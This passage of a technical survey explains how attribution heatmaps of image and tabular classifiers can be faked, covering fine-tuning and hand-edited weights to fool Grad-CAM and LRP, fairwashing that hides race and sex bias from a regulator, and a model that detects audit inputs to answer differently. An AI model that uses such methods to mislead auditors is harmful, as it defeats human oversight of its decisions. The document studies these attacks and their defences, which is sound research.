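The altered classifier discriminates against women exactly as much as before, but gender's share of the total magnitude has dropped from 95 per cent to 0.2 per cent. An auditor who saw the raw numbers might wonder why two huge scores cancel. Someone who saw only a chart scaled to a fixed total would conclude that the bank bases its decisions on finances. In photographs, neighbouring pixels can play a similar role to income and tax, because one pixel's value largely determines the other's.

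For curved surfaces, the proof doesn't give a practical way to build the altered network. Anders and colleagues looked for one by fine-tuning, with penalties for changing the outputs and for deviating from a target heatmap in the shape of the number 42. This worked on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and the false heatmaps also appeared on test images not used in fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by at most a quarter of a percentage point on the first two datasets and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. A single altered network produced false heatmaps with vanilla gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

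The proof also suggests a remedy. If $P$ is the operation that keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface, then

$$\hat h_g(x) = P\,\nabla g(x)$$

is the same for any two networks that agree on the surface. In the toy example, $P$ turns both (2, 0) and (2, 50) into (2, 0).

Because the surface is unknown, Anders and colleagues have to estimate it. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fit a flat plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The nearest neighbours in CIFAR-10 are too dissimilar for this, so they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and use it to derive the directions along the surface. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they expect it to be computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

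The projection also discards true information. The projected heatmap of $g$ does not show that the output would jump if the second pixel lit up, which a hospital about to buy a new scanner would want to know.

### Curvature and small changes to the image

Someone who controls only the image can still change the gradient's direction sharply with a small change to it if the network's output is curved. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this and shows that perturbing images can move heatmaps onto arbitrary targets.

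All images with the same score form a surface, much as all points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. Where the surface is flat, the gradient points in the same direction everywhere. Where it bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

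$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same score, and $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1. The distance $d_g(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between them. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near $p$. For comparison, a circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$.

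The number $\beta$ appears because the theorem applies to networks that use a smooth version of ReLU called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ makes softplus almost identical to ReLU, and a small one rounds off the kink at zero. The constant $C$ consists of products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, divided by the smallest length of the unscaled gradient in the neighbourhood. The theorem therefore requires that this length never falls to zero. It also requires the part of the surface near $p$ to be in one piece.

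If the curvature is 0.1 and the images are a distance of 1 apart, the two scaled gradients differ by at most 0.1, which is an angle of about 6 degrees. If the curvature is 100, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because two gradients scaled to length 1 can never differ by more than 2. The bound can become this loose in deep networks because $C$ can grow very quickly with the number of layers. For ordinary ReLU networks, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The theorem can therefore guarantee that a smooth enough network is robust, but a large bound doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable. The theorem also covers only the gradient, although Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for LRP based on their experiments.

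Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the heatmap with a small $\beta$, around 1, without changing the network that makes the predictions. They prove that for a network with a single layer, this method, called β-smoothing, matches SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and a particular bell-shaped noise. For deeper networks the two methods produce similar heatmaps, but β-smoothing needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. The smoothed heatmap describes a rounded-off copy of the network rather than the network itself. They suggest that future work could instead change the training so that the network itself becomes less vulnerable.

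### What complete and linear methods cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods can be useless for some of the questions people use them to answer, even if they satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, every pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

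Suppose three networks each take a single pixel as input. All three output 0 at the baseline, where the pixel is 0, and 1 for an image in which the pixel is 2, so any complete method must give the pixel a score of 1.

| Output as the pixel goes from 0 to 2 | Integrated Gradients | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs to 1 halfway, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| Climbs steadily to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Climbs to 2 halfway, then falls to 1 | 1 | −1 |

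Making the pixel slightly brighter would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third. The score of 1 doesn't distinguish these cases. Sundararajan and colleagues used the first network to show that vanilla gradient misses an important input, but vanilla gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change in all three cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of question as a test between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one pixel changes by up to $\delta$, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user applies some rule to the heatmap and picks one. Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, sensitivity is its chance when the second is true, and both refer to the network on which the rule does worst. For every rule and every complete and linear method,

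$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No rule based on the heatmap can do better than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both, or always choosing the second hypothesis, which gives 0 and 1.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of small changes, as a black image usually does. The family of possible networks must be able to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line behaviour outside it, and ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for the straight-line hypotheses used here. As in the table, the proof keeps the behaviour near the image and tilts the straight line outside the range to give the score any desired value.

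A score of zero on the scanner label therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the label, and a positive score doesn't show that a brighter label would raise the predicted risk of disease. Networks trained on real data may behave better than the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They show that even in the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the score and the true slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

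They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were about as bad as the complete and linear methods, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain the poor results.

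These experiments changed one pixel at a time, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels. This makes the experiments further from medical practice than the theorem, because a radiologist looks at regions.

It leaves other ways of answering the same questions open. Vanilla gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether the output is sensitive to a pixel if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they propose to alter the pixel and run the network again. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the pixel, $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm and detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

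$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, five trials detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs. This makes the test feasible for one suspicious label, but a whole X-ray would need too many runs.

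Later work derives similar limits from correlations between features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for simple feature scores, even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, and gives a positive result for that approach. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, concludes that a complete ranking of strongly correlated features can't be both faithful and stable. For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels carry the same information, and two equally accurate networks each rely on a different one. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change when one network replaces the other. This fits Watson and colleagues' finding that a new random seed is enough to change the heatmaps.

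### From existence proofs to trained networks

Anders and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a smooth function with the desired heatmaps exists, but not that a network of the same size can compute it or that fine-tuning a given network will find it. Their experiments suggest that fine-tuning often gets close, at least for small images, with a slight loss of accuracy.

The proofs also don't show that ordinary training produces such networks. In the toy example it wouldn't, because training changes the weight of $x_2$ in proportion to the value of $x_2$, which is always zero. A weight that starts near zero therefore stays there and never reaches 50. But if a supplier sets the weight to 50, further training on real images won't lower it unless the training also penalises large weights.

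Deep networks are harder to analyse. Anders and colleagues argue that training leaves the slopes away from the surface essentially random, which would explain why raw gradient heatmaps look noisy. Srinivas and Fleuret instead ask why these gradients so often highlight the object if they could be anything.

They hypothesize that a classifier's scores also describe, roughly, what images of each class look like. The gradient would then show which changes make an image more typical of its class, and these tend to involve the object. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that made the scores describe the data either better or worse. They then removed the pixels ranked least important by each network's gradients and measured the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the networks whose scores described the data better did well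 on this test, while those from the network whose scores described it worse did worst.

More surprisingly, the gradients from the networks with the better description identified the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary network more accurately than that network's own gradients did. This suggests that heatmaps look sensible partly because of the images, not only because of how the network separates the classes.

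The evidence isn't conclusive, because a simple penalty on large gradients worked about as well, though it wasn't designed to make the scores describe the data better. The extra term also reduced accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should make the scores describe the data. None of these theorems involves an expert's mask or limits how much a supplier may retrain, so they cannot be used to predict the best-worst gap of any particular pipeline.

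## Experiments that retrain ImageNet classifiers to give false heatmaps

A supplier can often make an ordinary network produce false heatmaps by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further after its initial training. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed this for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, which they believed was the first study of weight manipulation. They downloaded the networks with weights already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on consumer graphics cards. The false heatmaps also appeared on images outside the training set.

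### The training objective

To the usual classification loss $\mathcal L_C$, Heo and colleagues add a penalty $\mathcal L_F$, which measures how far the heatmaps are from what the attacker wants:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_C(D; w) + \lambda\,\mathcal L_F(D_{\text{fool}}; w, w_0)$$

Here $w$ is the current weights and $w_0$ the original ones. $D$ is the ImageNet training set, and $D_{\text{fool}}$ contains the images used to compute the penalty. $\lambda$, which is between 0.25 and 15 in the experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. The attribution method computes the heatmap from the weights, so training can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the heatmap. Grad-CAM itself uses a gradient, so training with it requires the gradient of a gradient.

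They tried four penalties. Location fooling pulls every heatmap toward the same mask $m$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{location}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|h_{y_i}(w) - m\big\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $h_{y_i}$ is the heatmap of image $i$ for its true class, and $d$ is the number of cells in each heatmap. The mask is 1 in a frame around the edge of the image and 0 in the middle. The frame's thickness is a seventh of the image's width, so it covers 24 of the 49 cells on a 7 by 7 grid.

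Top-k fooling sums the absolute values of the new scores of the pixels that ranked in the top $k$ per cent of the original heatmap. Training pushes these scores toward zero but does not specify which pixels should score highly instead. Centre-of-mass fooling rewards moving the heatmap's centre of mass away from its original position. For example, if cells 1, 2 and 3 in a row score 3, 1 and 0, their centre of mass is at position 1.25. If the scores change to 0, 1 and 3, it moves to 2.75.

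These three penalties aim only for uninformative heatmaps, which Heo and colleagues call passive fooling. Their active fooling swaps the heatmaps of two classes, African elephant ($c_1$) and fire truck ($c_2$). For each image, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2d}\Big(\big\|h_{c_1}(w) - h_{c_2}(w_0)\big\|^2 + \big\|h_{c_2}(w) - h_{c_1}(w_0)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The swap needs images that contain both objects. The researchers made 1,300 of these by arranging two photographs of each class in a two-by-two block, and varied the positions so the network couldn't memorise where each heatmap belonged. They used 1,100 of the images for training and 200 for testing. The classification loss still used ordinary ImageNet images, which they consider essential for keeping the network accurate.

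### The fooling success rate

The fooling success rate is the share of test images on which a measure of the manipulation passes a threshold.

| Manipulation | Measure for each image | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Mean squared difference from the frame mask | 0.2 or less |
| Top-k | Scores left on the original top pixels | 0.3 or less |
| Centre of mass | Shift of the centre, divided by the image diagonal | 0.1 or more |
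| Swap | Rank correlation with the other class's original heatmap, minus rank correlation with its own | 0.5 or more |

Heo and colleagues set these thresholds by comparing the measures with the heatmaps at different stages of fine-tuning and judging when the heatmaps looked successfully altered.

The thresholds differ in strictness. If scores run from 0 to 1, a heatmap on a 7 by 7 grid can be completely wrong in 9 of its 49 cells and still count as a success for location fooling. For centre-of-mass fooling, a shift of about one cell is enough. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the study, objected in the published reviews that the success rate measures the change in the heatmaps only indirectly. The success rate also doesn't measure alignment, because none of the penalties uses an expert's mask.

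### Success rates and lost accuracy

The next table gives each manipulation's success rate against the attribution method it targeted, measured on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The numbers in brackets show the drop in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, on all 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. The original networks reached 72.4, 76.1 and 74.4 per cent.

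| Manipulation and target | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2 (0.9) | 97.3 (1.9) | 81.8 (0.7) |
| Location, LRP | 87.5 (0.6) | 83.2 (3.1) | 26.6 (1.9) |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0 (0.3) | 99.9 (1.4) | 98.3 (1.3) |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3 (0.8) | 61.5 (2.4) | 53.8 (2.1) |
| Centre of mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0 (1.8) | 67.3 (1.4) | 72.7 (2.0) |
| Centre of mass, LRP | 99.9 (2.0) | 63.3 (2.7) | 51.9 (1.6) |

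In these experiments, LRP stops at one of the network's last layers, because Heo and colleagues found this version easier to manipulate than pixel-level LRP. When they continued the calculation down to the pixels, the heatmaps were still false, and the true objects often had low or negative scores.

Location fooling of Grad-CAM worked on most images in all three networks and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The largest drop in accuracy in the table is 3.1 points, or about 1,550 more errors on the 50,000 images. Someone who knows ResNet50's original accuracy might notice this drop, but a hospital buying a network made for its own task has no original accuracy to compare against.

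The fine-tuned networks may also disagree with the originals on more images than these losses suggest, because $\mathcal L_C$ rewards correct labels rather than agreement with the original predictions. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) later used the same framework but rewarded agreement with the original network's outputs, which suits an attacker who wants to replace a network already in use.

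### Swapping the elephant and the fire truck

The swap's success rate depended heavily on the network. On VGG19 with LRP as the target, the swap succeeded for 94.5 per cent of the elephant heatmaps and 95.0 per cent of the fire truck heatmaps. With Grad-CAM as the target, the rates were 1.0 and 70.0 per cent. On ResNet50, the swap succeeded more often with Grad-CAM as the target (76.0 and 87.5 per cent) than with LRP (34.0 and 31.5 per cent). On DenseNet121, it almost never succeeded with either target.

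Heo and colleagues suggest that the network's complexity is a factor. They also say their threshold may be too strict, since some DenseNet121 heatmaps had visibly spread to the wrong object.

A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that tests on composite images and a single pair of classes could show that the swap works for any two objects in the same photograph. The study also includes a real photograph of a circus elephant pulling a fire truck, for which the heatmaps of two manipulated VGG19 networks highlighted the truck as the reason for the prediction "Indian elephant". However, the success rates come entirely from the composites.

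Heo and colleagues report that the lost accuracy was not concentrated in the two swapped classes, but they tested only 50 images per class. VGG19's accuracy on fire trucks fell from 94 to 78 per cent when LRP was the target, while some of the other accuracies rose.

### Effects on other attribution methods

Fooling one method sometimes fooled others too, depending on the model. When Heo and colleagues retrained VGG19 to move its Grad-CAM heatmaps onto the frame, the LRP heatmaps also moved there on only 5.8 per cent of the images, and the vanilla gradient heatmaps, computed at the same layer, on none. The same manipulation of DenseNet121 moved the vanilla gradient heatmaps on 92.1 per cent of the images and the LRP heatmaps on 0.4 per cent.

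Manipulations of LRP generally transfer more to other methods. Centre-of-mass fooling of LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 50 to 67 per cent of the images, depending on the network. In VGG19, targeting LRP swapped 96.5 per cent of the Grad-CAM heatmaps for both classes, more than any other target did, including Grad-CAM itself. Heo and colleagues believe the transfer occurs partly because all three methods use some form of gradient, but they do not explain the asymmetry.

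Comparing several methods could therefore expose some manipulated networks, but the comparison isn't dependable. The methods also disagree about unmanipulated networks, and Anders and colleagues showed that one altered network can produce false heatmaps with several methods at once. A method can pass the test that replaces a network's weights with random ones and still be vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning, as Grad-CAM is.

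### Did the network's reasoning change?

Fine-tuning might have changed what the networks rely on. If a network had started to use the frame of the image, a heatmap over the frame would be faithful. One NeurIPS reviewer similarly asked whether a developer who retrains a biased network until its explanations look acceptable might have fixed the bias.

Heo and colleagues addressed the question with a pixel-removal test called AOPC, developed by Samek and colleagues. The test ranks the parts of an image by their scores in a heatmap, scrambles the highest-ranked part and records how far the class score drops. It then scrambles the next part as well, and so on. After $L$ steps, the result for one image is the average drop so far:

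$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(S_c(x^{(0)}) - S_c(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

$x^{(0)}$ is the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image with $k$ parts scrambled. Suppose the score starts at 10 and falls to 6, 4 and 3. The drops from the starting score are 0, 4, 6 and 7, which average 4.25. If a different heatmap's ordering of the parts lowers the score only to 9, 9 and 8, the average drop is 1. The first heatmap better identifies what the network depends on.

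They ran the test on 10,000 images with the original DenseNet121 and a version whose Grad-CAM heatmaps they had altered by top-k fooling. They scrambled each image in three orders: following the original network's heatmap, following the altered network's heatmap, and at random.

Scrambling the image in the order given by the original heatmap had almost the same effect on both networks. Following the false heatmap's order lowered the scores less than random scrambling did in both networks. The altered DenseNet121 therefore still depended on much the same regions as before, although its heatmap no longer highlighted them.

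This is good evidence about only one of the study's 24 altered networks (three architectures, four manipulations and two target methods). That network lost 1.3 points of accuracy, while others lost more than twice as much and may have changed more in other ways. Even for the tested network, an average over 10,000 images can hide a minority on which it started to use something else.

### Changing the heatmap without retraining

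Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, edit a network by hand, which avoids the question about reasoning. They add one filter to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, make its feature map contain a chosen picture multiplied by a large constant, and connect this map to the next layer with large weights.

The added picture would normally distort the class scores. Because it is the same for every image, it adds a fixed amount to each neuron in the next layer, and lowering the neuron's bias (a constant added to its input) by that amount restores its old output. For example, if the values in the extra feature map sum to 500 and every weight is 10, each neuron receives an extra 5,000, and lowering its bias by 5,000 cancels this.

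The extra map never changes, but the class score would be very sensitive to any change in it. Grad-CAM therefore gives this map a very large weight, and it dominates the heatmap.

Viering and colleagues edited VGG-16 in this way so that every heatmap showed a smiley face. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was 71.592 per cent before the edit and 71.594 per cent after, a difference they attribute to rounding. In exact arithmetic, the original and edited networks give the same output for any image, so the edit cannot have changed what the predictions depend on.

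Somebody who looked at a few heatmaps would notice the smiley face. In another version, a small random network generates a different pattern for each image, which makes the manipulation harder to spot. The scores change by no more than 0.01. Other versions depend on a trigger in the image.

The method has weaknesses that fine-tuning doesn't share. An inspector could find the extra filter by comparing the network with the standard VGG-16, which has 512 filters in that layer. Vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients would also expose the smiley version, because the edit doesn't change the function the network computes. Viering and colleagues gave stronger evidence than Heo and colleagues that a heatmap can change while the reasoning stays the same, but Heo and colleagues' fine-tuned networks are a more realistic threat because they keep the standard architecture.

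### Attempts to detect or prevent the manipulation

Small random changes to an image can reveal that someone has tampered with it. Heo and colleagues tested whether noise could also reveal tampering with a network's weights. They added increasing random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 that they had retrained so that its LRP heatmaps highlighted the image's frame. Its accuracy declined much like that of the original network, and the fooling success rate did not change radically. They conclude that detecting or undoing the manipulation would not be simple.

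A NeurIPS reviewer suggested another way to try to undo the manipulation, besides noise, which was to fine-tune the altered network again with the ordinary objective and the original training data. The published study includes no result for this test, though any customer with enough labelled images could run it.

Adversarial training didn't prevent the manipulation. Heo and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet50, then continued that training while using location fooling to move its Grad-CAM heatmaps onto the frame of the image. The heatmaps moved, and accuracy held steady on both ordinary and perturbed images. Heo and colleagues show the shift with example heatmaps rather than success rates.

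SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and retraining VGG19 to fool it lowered the model's top-5 accuracy by about 10 points. Results on chest X-rays conflict with this finding.

### The regulator's problem

Heo and colleagues show the practical danger with a network that predicts income from census-type data. LRP gave high scores to race and sex. The researchers then retrained the network using location fooling, with a mask that set the target scores of these two features to zero. The retrained network had essentially the same accuracy, but its explanations no longer gave race and sex much importance.

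In their scenario, a regulator checks a network like this for accuracy and fairness. The regulator can easily test accuracy on new data, but judges fairness by looking at the explanations. The developer submits only the altered network. Developers don't usually disclose the original network or its training data, so the regulator has no earlier explanations for comparison.

The example doesn't establish that the altered network was still biased. The pixel-removal test used a different network and different photographs, so it can't show whether this one still used race and sex. The regulator couldn't tell either, so the explanation is poor evidence of fairness. Anders and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody should treat widely used explanation methods as proof that a decision process is fair and sensible.

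A regulator who can run the network could change a person's recorded race or sex and see whether the prediction changes. This is close to the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues propose. However, developers can prepare for artificial inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which both feed the model altered records. The model in this attack includes a detector for such records, so it can give harmless predictions for them and biased ones for real people. A direct test could fail in the same way if its records look artificial.

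Regulators who can only query a company's service are worse off. The company can leave its original model unchanged and explain its decisions with a second model that looks fair. According to Baniecki and Biecek, experiments by Le Merrer and Trédan indicate that detecting this takes an impractically large number of queries. *Fairwashing* (2019) studies this risk for simpler models and presents an algorithm that searches for lists of rules that closely imitate a model and also satisfy a fairness criterion.

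Some evidence suggests that an auditor can rank competing explanations without knowing which one is correct. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and reports that its evaluation method, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. These experiments used tabular data, not images. Ranking also helps only if someone has produced the correct explanation, and the regulator in the income example has only the false one.

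### Newer networks and other kinds of explanation

The closest successor, *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025), extends location fooling to newer networks. The team fine-tuned DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny for one epoch (one pass through the training data), which took about five hours per network on a single graphics card.

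Their target was again a frame around the image. For DenseNet-121, they set 28 of the 49 cells to 1 so that the false heatmaps would be about as spread out as those of networks trained with human annotations, because a very concentrated or very diffuse heatmap might look suspicious.

Piland and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 ImageNet images. For Grad-CAM, it ranged from 0.10 on DenseNet-121 to 0.25 on Inception-v3, with ConvNeXt-Tiny at 0.11. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to every cell changing by about 0.3 to 0.5. These changes are large, but the experiment didn't compare them with the effect of an ordinary epoch of fine-tuning, which might also have changed the heatmaps somewhat. Piland and colleagues also don't report the ImageNet networks' accuracy after the manipulation, so it's unclear whether it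 made them less accurate.

They do report accuracy for a smaller task, telling photographs of real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones, such as printouts and textured contact lenses. Over five training runs each, networks trained toward the frame averaged 97.7 per cent accuracy, and networks trained toward the regions that human annotators considered important averaged 97.2 per cent. On this task, one could not tell from accuracy whether the training had rewarded sensible heatmaps or meaningless ones.

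Piland and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM from the difference between a class's score and the average score of the other classes. The heatmaps then changed less than half as much on three of the four networks, but slightly more on ConvNeXt-Tiny. This suggests that fine-tuning alters the heatmaps partly by adding the same term to all the class scores, as Srinivas and Fleuret describe, though the ConvNeXt-Tiny result shows that this can't be the whole explanation. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) likewise claims that a heatmap of the difference between two classes still shows the decisive regions after passive fooling.

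Piland and colleagues reject pixel-removal tests for this setting, arguing that these tests measure how the network responds to altered pixels, while passive fooling involves manipulated activations. Their own measure shows how far a heatmap moved, but not whether the network's reasoning also changed. The pixel-removal test, though flawed, does address that question.

For vision transformers on ImageNet, the closest evidence concerns feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that show what a single part of a network responds to. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) changed these images by altering the weights of the large transformer ViT-L/32. Accuracy fell from 77.0 per cent to between 76.0 and 76.6 per cent at moderate settings, and to 72.4 per cent when the attack gave the manipulation higher priority. The trade-off resembles the one for heatmaps,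 but a feature visualisation doesn't explain a single prediction, so the result doesn't show how easily the same transformer's heatmaps could be manipulated.

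## Experiments that retrain chest X-ray classifiers toward and away from expert masks

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could be moved toward or away from regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays, whereas the ImageNet experiments had moved them onto a frame, a smiley face or the wrong object. They fine-tuned each network once to pull its heatmaps onto the radiologists' masks and once to push them off, and used the difference in overlap between the two versions to measure how robust the explanation pipeline is. Some pipelines showed a large difference and others almost none. A large difference is good evidence that a supplier can move the heatmaps, but a small one is much harder to interpret.

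### The two losses

Baniecki and colleagues adapted the fine-tuning procedure of Heo and colleagues, but gave every image its own target, the radiologists' mask for the finding in question. They set a heatmap's negative scores to zero, because only positive scores count in favour of the predicted class, and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. The alignment loss is the squared difference between the result and the mask, summed over the pixels and averaged over the $n$ images in a set $X$:

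$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X}\big\|g(f,x)_{[0,1]} - M(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is the attribution method, and the mask $M(x)$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. To push the heatmaps off the mask, they invert it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{misalign}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X}\big\|g(f,x)_{[0,1]} - (1 - M(x))\big\|^2$$

Suppose an image has four pixels with scores of −1, 0, 2 and 4, and the mask covers the last two. Clipping and rescaling turn the scores into 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Only the third pixel differs from the mask (0, 0, 1, 1), so the alignment loss is 0.5² = 0.25. All four pixels differ from the inverted mask (1, 1, 0, 0), so the loss is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.25. Training on the inverted mask would therefore raise the heatmap values of the first two pixels and lower those of the last two.

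Fine-tuning adds one of these losses to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$$

The classification loss penalizes changes that improve the heatmaps but make the network's diagnoses less accurate. The number $\alpha$ balances the two aims, and Baniecki and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1$ was enough. Since one X-ray can show several findings, each with its own mask, they fine-tuned for one finding at a time and combined the results afterwards.

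### The best-worst gap

Let $\mathcal D$ be mass accuracy or rank accuracy. The best-worst gap $\mathcal R$ is the average difference in $\mathcal D$ between the two fine-tuned versions of the same network:

$$\mathcal R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X}\Big[\mathcal D\big(g(f_{\text{align}},x)_{[0,1]}, M(x)\big) - \mathcal D\big(g(f_{\text{misalign}},x)_{[0,1]}, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

For example, three images might have these mass accuracies:

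| Image | Version trained toward the masks | Version trained away | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The gap is (0.30 + 0.10 − 0.05) / 3, or about 0.12. On the third image, the heatmap from the version trained away from the masks happens to overlap more with the expert mask, so the difference is negative. If training has hardly any effect on the heatmaps, such differences can make the gap slightly negative.

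If the rank gap $\mathcal R$ is 0.24 and a mask contains 100 pixels, the version trained toward the masks typically has about 24 more of its 100 brightest pixels inside the mask than the version trained away. We can't tell from the gap where the original network fell between the two. A gap of 0.2 could mean that training toward the masks raised the overlap by 0.2 and training away from them left it unchanged.

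### A pilot with Grad-CAM

Baniecki and colleagues first tried the procedure on DenseNet-121, using Grad-CAM heatmaps for two chest X-ray findings. They fine-tuned the model on the CheXlocalize test images and measured the results on the validation images.

| Finding | Version | AUROC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Toward the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Away from the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 |
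| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Toward the masks | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Away from the masks | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the heatmap's brightest point lay inside the mask on 93 per cent of the images in one version of the network and on none in the other, although both versions had the same AUROC. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* reports that radiologists also score above 0.9 on this measure for the same finding, though on different images. A hospital that saw only the first version could conclude that the network locates the finding as well as a radiologist does.

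Both retrained versions also had a higher AUROC than the original, possibly because the classification loss trained them further on 668 images labeled by consensus of five radiologists. A developer who chose the network with the highest AUROC could therefore select the one whose heatmaps always miss the expert masks.

Most of the change in the heatmaps was toward the masks, because the original heatmaps overlapped with them so little. For atelectasis, training away from the masks reduced the average IoU by only 0.01, to 0.07.

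These starting points may be low partly because Baniecki and colleagues used a single network. Saporta and colleagues averaged the heatmaps from ten saved stages of training for each finding. When they used only the best stage, IoU was worse for all ten findings and the hit rate was worse for six.

### Twenty-four pipelines

In the main experiment, Baniecki and colleagues compared three architectures: DenseNet-201, a deeper relative of DenseNet-121; ViT-base, a standard vision transformer; and Swin-ViT-base, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. They combined each with the explanation methods vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and LRP.

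They trained the networks on 219,329 CheXpert images from several starting points and kept two of these for the comparison. One was random weights. The other was weights from a network that someone had already trained on RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images. Before fine-tuning, the AUROCs, averaged over the findings, were:

| Starting point | DenseNet | ViT | Swin-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
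| Random weights | 0.761 | 0.734 | 0.758 |
| RadImageNet | 0.772 | 0.749 | 0.758 |

Baniecki and colleagues combined three architectures, four methods and two starting points into 24 pipelines. They fine-tuned each one both toward and away from the expert masks for 25 epochs on the 668 CheXlocalize test images, then measured the gap on the 234 validation images, which come from other patients. They covered nine findings and left out support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

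They used default settings for the attribution methods, including a baseline of 0 for Integrated Gradients. They had scaled the pixels to between −1 and 1, so this baseline is mid-grey rather than black, assuming they explained the scaled images. Mid-grey pixels then always score zero, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the heatmaps.

The next table shows the rank gaps. The AUROCs in brackets are for the versions trained toward and away from the masks, in that order.

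| Pipeline | From random weights | From RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|
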